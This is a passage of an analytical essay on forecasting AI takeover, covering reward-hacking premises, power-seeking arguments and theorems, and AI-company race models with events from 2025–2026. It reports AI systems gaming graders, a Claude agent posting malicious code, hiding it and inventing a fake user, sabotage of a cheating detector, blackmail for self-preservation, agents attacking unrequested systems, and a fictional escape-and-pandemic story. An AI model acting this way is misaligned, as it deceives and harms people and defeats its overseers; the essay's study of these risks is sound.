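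In the argument, reward hacking is one reason such systems might have goals that people do not share. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the worry that training rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In Christiano's example, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task, hid what it had done from the person who maintained the software there, and invented a second user to argue on its behalf. The incident is alarming and fits the mechanism, but many other causes could have produced it. Attributing it to reward hacking in training would require ruling out those causes, as Kutasov and colleagues tried to do for blackmail.

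Even if the mechanism is as strong as Christiano thinks, it leads to a takeover within three years only with further premises:

1. Developers build superintelligence in that time.
2. Its training still rewards gaming the score in ways that the graders miss.
3. What it learns from this is a set of goals that it pursues in many situations, and not just a habit of cheating on tests.
4. Countermeasures that work on today's models fail on much more capable ones.
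5. Developers and governments don't notice the problem in time, or notice it and carry on.
6. The systems are able to seize control and keep it while people resist.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar list explicitly, arguing that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction.

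The evidence for the first premise has become much stronger. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to an assessment by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and most of the tasks involved in overpowering a government have no answer that a computer can check. Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if the pace of progress had doubled. Christiano expects superintelligence to be good at learning from experience in the real world, which would close much of the gap between the two kinds of task, though no experiment on present models can confirm this.

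Most of the good news on the second and fourth premises comes from current models. Permission to cheat prevented much of the spread in MacDiarmid's study, advice about dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on three tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 resisted its teammates' example. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working as a researcher, found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it tackled, without making the models less capable. However, that study measured success on the benchmarks it was trying to improve, and Kutasov and colleagues found that such success can mislead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

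According to Patel, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together could do better than any one of them. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a system able to deceive its graders might defeat all three approaches at once.

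The third premise is harder to assess. The model in MacDiarmid's study tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating, which looks more like a goal than a habit. But much of the cheating in Vaid's experiments depended on what was in view and largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over. Nobody knows which result is the better guide to a system trained for far longer on far more tasks. AI could also be dangerous even if the premise is false, since a system that merely cheats whenever it can could do great damage without having any goal of ruling people.

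Christiano supports the fifth premise by arguing that if developers delayed releasing a dangerous system, someone might steal it or the methods used to build it, and that each company is tempted to continue because it expects others to. He thinks that "our brakes are not good enough". But he also said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, so the premise depends partly on choices people have yet to make. For the sixth premise, he argues that a capable system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government. This is a plausible account of how a takeover could happen, but it isn't based on a measured rate.

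If each premise has a certain chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each step has a 90% chance, P is 53%, close to Christiano's coin flip. At 80% each, P is 26%, and at 60% it is under 5%. Two people who agree entirely about reward hacking and differ only moderately about everything else can therefore have forecasts ten times apart. The calculation can also give too low a figure, because people tend to underestimate the chance of each step when a story has many steps, and because a takeover could happen without reward hacking.

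Christiano's earlier forecasts suggest that the mechanism contributes little to the number. In 2023, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He already knew about reward hacking, which researchers had described well before then. By 2026, he had mainly changed his estimate of how fast AI was advancing. Like the meteorologists who foresaw Sandy's turn, he revised his forecast because he had new information about current conditions, not because he had discovered a new law.

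His forecast improves on Marx's by giving a date, but a single outcome will not settle much. If there is no takeover by the end of 2029, a forecast of 1% will have given that result only about twice the probability that a forecast of 50% did. And if governments slow AI development, as he hopes, the 50% forecast will not have been tested, because it assumed that they would not. Forecasts about the next model would be more informative. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the range in which the result should fall. Developers could likewise record, before training a model, how often they expect it to cheat, on which kinds of task and after which precautions. They would find out within months whether they were right.

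## The argument that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power

Reward hacking is one way an AI system might come to have dangerous goals. An older argument does not depend on where the goals come from. According to this argument, almost any goal would give a capable enough system a reason to stay switched on and to acquire money, computers and influence, since these help with almost everything. If this is right, a forecaster could predict something important about future AI systems without knowing their goals.

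### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known early version is by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in 2008. A few years later Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess:

- If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this.
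- More computing power, or money for chess books and tutors, would help it win, so it has a reason to get them, by theft if necessary.
- If someone changed its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
- Nothing in its goal counts against harming people who get in the way.

The argument depends very little on the chess example, but it does assume that the system consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended this assumption with the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person will travel in circles and pay for every trip. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies. Current language models do not obviously have one consistent goal, so this is a substantial assumption.

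Omohundro called these reasons "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This wording implies that counteracting a drive removes it, whereas for Bhaskar a counteracted tendency is still present, as gravity is when a man stands upright. By 2013 Omohundro had changed the definition to tendencies that "will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them", which is closer to Bhaskar's view because it allows a drive to exist without its usual result.

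The difference matters for designing safeguards. Suppose developers add a penalty for theft to the robot's goal. Money is still just as useful for winning at chess, so the robot still has a reason to look for ways of getting it that the penalty doesn't cover. Bhaskar's version therefore describes this better, and it gives developers a reason to keep checking the penalty for gaps.

Omohundro also moved between Whately's two meanings of "tendency". He defined drives as causes that something might counteract, but told his audience that if they tried to unplug the robot, "it will try to stop you". That forecast is justified only because he had specified that the robot wanted nothing except chess. He did not think the outcome was unavoidable for real systems. He recommended giving them cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, and pointed out that laws usually keep human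 sociopaths, an estimated 4% of the population, from causing harm.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's reasoning supports the first claim well, but predicting a takeover requires the third.

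Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, and did so without turning the planet into computers. One case doesn't refute the argument, particularly if the system had no means of seizing the planet. But it shows that we can't predict that a system will seize more resources just from knowing that they would help with its task.

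### What Turner's theorem counts

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express "almost any goal" mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at a leading conference in 2021. They studied agents in simplified worlds with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They wrote that agents "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions, that is, for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

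A small example shows what this means. An agent can stop now, which puts it in end state A for good, or go on and then choose one of three other end states, B, C and D. Only the end state matters. If we draw the four values at random and independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Going on is therefore best three times in four. With n other end states instead of three, the chance is

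n / (n + 1)

which is 99.9% when n is 1,000.

Turner and colleagues proved a version that doesn't require random draws. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. State A gets the highest value in 6 of these, so going on is best in the other 18. They say a result holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements support the result as oppose it.

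They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the definition subtracts because the agent can't change it. The weight the agent gives to later rewards is γ, between 0 and 1, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If the values in the example are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a power of 1/2 in state A. If it goes on, it can take the best of three values, so its power is 3/4.

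Shutdown resembles state A, since a machine switched off for good can't move to any other state. Turner and colleagues proved that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid such states. They illustrated this with a moment in the video game Pac-Man when turning left means immediate death. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

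An agent could avoid being switched off without trying to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents of this kind would gather resources at other agents' expense, and said they did not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

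The route that leads to more power is not always the best one. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, it was optimal for only a third of reward functions. Power is an average across goals, so a route can offer more power by being much better for a few goals, even if it is slightly worse for most.

### Why the count does not describe what training produces

The figure of three in four is a proportion of reward functions. It can't be taken as the probability that a real system prefers to go on, because developers don't choose a system's values at random. A developer who wants the agent to stop when told will try to give stopping a high value, and may succeed or fail. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

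Thorstad shows how much the count depends on the way we describe the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small example, we could split state A into nine harmless states, one for each number of sheep. There would then be twelve end states, and stopping would be best nine times in twelve instead of one time in four, even though what training does has not changed.

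Thorstad sympathises with the answer that a sensible agent would not treat nine kinds of sheep-counting as nine separate prizes. But this answer means we have to know something about what the agent values before we can count anything. That seems to me a decisive objection to using the theorem as a forecast.

The informal argument still holds, because more can happen in the world than inside a switched-off machine. A system with goals for anything in that world can usually do more to achieve them while it is running. But this is Omohundro's reasoning again, and it is not quantitative.

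Turner extended the theorem and later came to oppose this use of it. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), no longer requires agents to act optimally. It covers any decision-maker whose choices we can redirect by changing a setting, such as its goal. That includes agents that settle for a good enough result. The proof still relies on counting settings, though, and does not establish which ones training will produce.

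In a 2024 memo on his website, turntrout, Turner called both papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving such theorems. One of his reasons is that the reward in training is a number that controls how strongly each attempt changes the network, and the finished system need not have it as a goal.

His other reason is that counting gives badly wrong predictions about training. He quotes the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. There are vastly more ways to get those 992 right and most of the rest wrong than to get nearly all 100 million right. Going by the count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums. Real networks learn to add, though, because training favours some solutions over others, which counting leaves out.

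In his post about the sequel on turntrout, Turner says he is still proud of the first paper and thinks the second has some chance of applying to realistic agents. The memo explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. This exception has become more important because, by 2026, the strongest models work as agents, often on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Turner's criticism removes one reason to expect such agents to seek power, but gives no reason to expect that they won't.

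Thorstad does offer a reason. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on sensible moral grounds. This is weak evidence of how the model would act, since the model in MacDiarmid's study also behaved well in conversation while misbehaving as an agent.

Current models sometimes act to preserve themselves, as Claude 4 and some others did in the fictional blackmail test. Newer models have done this much less often in that test.

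### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The most prominent recent forecast is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, answers the question in its title with the example of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its success in reaching its goals likewise becomes easier to predict, even as its actions become harder to predict.

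An endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Nobody can follow the molecules of an ice cube in a cup of hot tea, but everyone knows that it will melt. Weather forecasters, however, can predict a storm's next few days much better than its position a month later. Whether a superintelligence would resemble the ice cube or the storm depends on why the endpoint is predictable.

In chess we know the program's goal, the two sides start with equal forces, and nothing off the board affects the result. We also have the records of a great many games, from which players calculate ratings. The stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

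E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%. No one has a rating for a superintelligence in a conflict with humanity, because no such conflict has taken place. Skill isn't always enough even in chess. A player left with only a king cannot win, however well they play.

A more basic problem is that the argument predicts only that an AI will achieve its goal, whatever that is. We know Stockfish's goal is checkmate. To predict that people will die, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that most goals an AI might have would be fatal for people if achieved. The comparison with Stockfish provides no evidence of that, so the forecast still depends on an argument about goals.

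Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. Those wants may turn out strange. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange purposes would see little use in keeping humans around. If it fought humans, they expect the fight to be as one-sided as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

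Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. This weakens the analogy, though engineers can correct only the faults they notice. He also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security could stop it at each step. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no serious safety testing. Kraus said in 2025 that this lack of testing was already unrealistic, and even less plausible for a future in which AI had reached Sable's level. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis, and leading developers do test their models for dangerous behaviour, though the models may recognise the tests.

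Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, given its title, ought to be full of evidence and isn't. Their charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. A forecast that specifies the endpoint but not the path is compatible with any number of peaceful years, much like Marx's prediction that the profit rate will fall "in the long run". But parts of the argument can be tested now. If training tends to produce strange and lasting goals, researchers should find more of them as systems become more capable and pursue longer tasks. Finding steadily fewer, in tests that the systems could not recognise as tests, would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares.

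Some countervailing mechanisms might operate even if an AI had bad goals and the strength to act on them. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If people could move to the territory of a rival AI, competition would limit how badly each AI treated them. An AI without rivals would benefit from keeping people productive. For example, an AI that could either seize goods worth 300 once or tax people 30 a year indefinitely would gain more from the tax if it cared about the period after the first ten years.

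This is a real consideration, but it holds only if people produce more for the AI than it could get by using their land and energy itself. If machines could yield 60 a year from the same resources, the AI would no longer have this reason to keep people. Even if people survived, they would have lost control of their future to an AI that taxed them as it pleased.

### From one system to a hundred

A tendency can turn into a forecast if it gets enough chances to produce its result. Suppose every advanced system has some tendency to seize power, and safeguards fail to contain it in a proportion p of systems. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among n systems is

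P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for ten systems, 63% for a hundred and above 99.99% for a thousand. A forecaster could then say that a failure will probably happen, even without knowing when, where or how. But the result changes greatly with the assumptions, as the following figures for 100 systems show.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one failure |
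|---|---|
| Each system has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| All share one safeguard, which has a 1% chance of being faulty | 1% |
| The 1% rate halves after every ten systems | 18% |
| The 1% rate rises by one percentage point after every ten systems | 99.7% |
| Independent 1% chances, but people can undo nine failures in ten | 9.5% (a failure nobody can undo) |

AI systems are unlikely to fail independently, since many are copies of the same model or come from similar training. A shared safeguard makes it much less likely that any system fails, but if it is faulty, all the systems fail at once. The chance that ten or more of the hundred fail is less than one in ten million if failures are independent, but 1% if the systems share a safeguard. Dependence therefore lowers the risk if a single failure would be catastrophic, but greatly raises it if a takeover would require many systems to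 act together.

Kraus thinks that billions of other AI agents might help people stop one that went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with one another instead. Failures may also spread, as cheating did among the agents in Vaid's experiments once one succeeded.

The failure rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because developers learn from failures and can use current systems to help make later ones safe. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of each system's chance of failing. If the rate halves after every ten systems, that sum stays below 20% however many systems developers build, so even a permanent tendency need not eventually prevail.

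Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the rate could jump instead, because a system weak enough to test safely differs from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on tests of the weaker system to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus answers that they give no clear reason to expect such a sharp break. Without a break, methods that work on each generation would have a fair chance of working on the next. Evidence from present systems alone can't settle the dispute, but developers can check whether safeguards that worked on one model still work on its successor.

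The 63% figure is a forecast of catastrophe only if nobody can recover from a failure. If people can switch the system off and repair the damage, a failure does some harm, but developers learn from it what to fix, which lowers the failure rate of later systems. Kraus expects visible accidents and disruptions before superintelligence arrives, and thinks public alarm could lead governments to act. This would not help with a system that hid its failure until it was too strong to stop.

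A forecaster also has to decide what counts as one system. A company may release three models in a year and run millions of copies of each. If each copy is a separate trial with a 1% chance of failure, disaster is virtually certain, but if each model is one trial, the chance for the year is about 3%. The copies share their faults but meet different situations, so the right number lies in between. To narrow it down, developers would need to record how often copies of a model fail separately and how often the same situation makes them all fail together.

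## Competition between AI companies and what incentives predict

How often safeguards fail depends partly on how much time and money developers spend on them. A common argument holds that competition reduces this spending, because a company that spends less on safety can spend more on making its models capable, and its rivals must do the same or fall behind. But an incentive is also a tendency, and other mechanisms may counteract it, so the argument doesn't establish that AI companies will skimp on safety, as many people conclude.

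### The race to the precipice

The argument owes its standard form to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They make four assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
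- The team with the highest c − s wins, so skimping on safety helps a team to win. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with skimping.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

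Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s and one of them lowers it by a small amount ε, that team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

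s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. It therefore stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety level falls to Δ/e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster even though it is certain to win. The table gives the average risk when µ is 1.

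| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both raise the risk here, except that adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

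The table also shows that a forecaster can predict little from the incentive alone. The incentive is the same in every row, yet the risk ranges from zero to 83%. Nobody has measured the enmity between real companies or how much time they save by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first powerful AI decides everything, so a team that comes second gets no other chance.

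### What later models have added

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

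Whether firms race depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research, and racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is above 5% a year, keeping pace is worth more to both firms because the extra growth no longer makes up for the risk. They may still race, because Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which the firms could settle into either racing or keeping pace. Below that range they race, and above it racing can't last, even though both firms care only about profit. So a forecaster who knows that companies are greedy and competitive also needs to know how dangerous they believe their products are.

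Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Knowing that a rival is close only frightens teams that choose once, but teams that can respond to each other can also use that knowledge to check that the other is holding back. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result seems the better guide.

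Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable during the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the accumulated danger by enough. Under a common rule that binds all labs, the hurdle is r, the rate at which they discount the future, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For each of N racing labs it is

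Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's head start helps a lab to win the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. The first term is larger than r because each lab causes only part of the danger, so it gains less safety by slowing alone than if all slowed together. The second term is what it loses to rivals by arriving later. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3%, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

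| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than it would under a rule common to all labs.

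Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that result. These figures are therefore not evidence that labs race, but the model does estimate how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and how much a common rule could then achieve.

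### Mechanisms that push the other way

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. A company that would have to pay for all the damage saves $100 million on average, so it buys the measure. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so it saves only $20 million on average and doesn't buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues along similar lines that competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety against many types of accident, but that the leading companies neglect research on catastrophic ones.

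Regulation can bind every company at once, so that none falls behind its competitors by complying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, which companies must test extensively before selling. AI companies face few such requirements so far, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how their voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The content of a rule matters too. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power but speed is not limited, racing labs also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because its labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers.

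Customers can refuse to buy unsafe products. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, the reverse of a race to the bottom. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of what it spends. Customers also have to be able to recognise a safe product. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay of that name by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars because it is clear who caused a crash, while it is much less clear who caused a harm linked to social media.

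Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what slows adoption. Before a new capability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. This gives people time to find faults, and a company that rushes out an unreliable model may not gain many users. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. An AI company that uses its newest model to build the next one doesn't have to wait either. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

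Good researchers are scarce, so staff have some power over their employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it is a powerful counterweight to the race to the bottom, which he says is "very real". As head of Anthropic, he has an interest in this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages other companies to race as well as to adopt responsible practices.

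Investors lose everything if a company destroys itself, but they also lose if it falls behind, and they are more familiar with the second danger. Agreements between firms to slow down together could remove the fear of being overtaken. But competition law makes some of these agreements risky, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they would need government support.

Governments have an interest in both avoiding disasters and staying ahead of rival countries. In autumn 2026 the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But within days President Trump rejected calls for closer cooperation (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

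Because there are so many forces on both sides, someone could treat the pressure from customers and staff as the law and competition as the interference, as Hodgson did with Marx's law of profit. To find out which has been stronger, we have to look at what companies did.

### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was preparing to lower its standards in response to what a competitor might do, which shows the incentive that competition creates.

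Two events over the next three months went the other way. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections it had promised for more dangerous models, although it had not established that this model required them. In July, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for more safety tests, and released it in August. Both events show a countervailing mechanism, though a mild one, because neither company gave up much time.

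The clearest case of a weakened commitment came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reason, that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is almost exactly what the race model would predict.

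The same revision did not weaken every part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which provides for regular risk reports and outside review. These take a company much less time than a pause, so the competitive incentive to avoid them is weaker. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, but frequent revision alone does not show that the incentive, or anything counteracting it, was operating.

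In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development because he was worried about how fast AI was improving and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, and has since begun doing so. This strengthened commitment shows a countervailing mechanism at work. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea of slowing down. Their support does not show such a mechanism, because racing companies also prefer a common slowdown, and saying so commits them to nothing.

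On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord is a countervailing mechanism aimed at safety practices. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

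Basu reports three other developments from the same week:

- The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits the incentive, but the executives may simply have thought the warnings mistaken.
- Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If that was the real reason, he expected shareholders to push against safety and avoided them, which makes the delay evidence of both the incentive and resistance to it. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may want much the same things.
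- A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's own share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This shows neither, since companies routinely warn investors of risks and carry on.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

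An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The doubts are about the technology, so they are not evidence of the incentive or of a countervailing mechanism. But employees who know the models also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first, which is evidence that insiders feel the incentive. Talking to a journalist is also one way staff can counteract it.

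Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

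This is the strongest evidence of a countervailing mechanism in the record, because the company gave up time that its rivals could use. It also contradicts a forecast from inside the industry. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. It is harder to say which mechanism was responsible, since pressure from staff, the hope of influencing legislation and fear of the next model would all have had the same result. Fudenberg and Koh's model would point to fear, because it predicts restraint once firms think the danger is high enough.

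### Why incentives are harder to test than training

MacDiarmid and colleagues could retrain a model with one line of its instructions changed, but nobody can rerun the AI industry without competition, or with twice as many companies. Bhaskar thought this was true of society in general. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and they differ in founders, investors and products as well as in how much competitive pressure they face.

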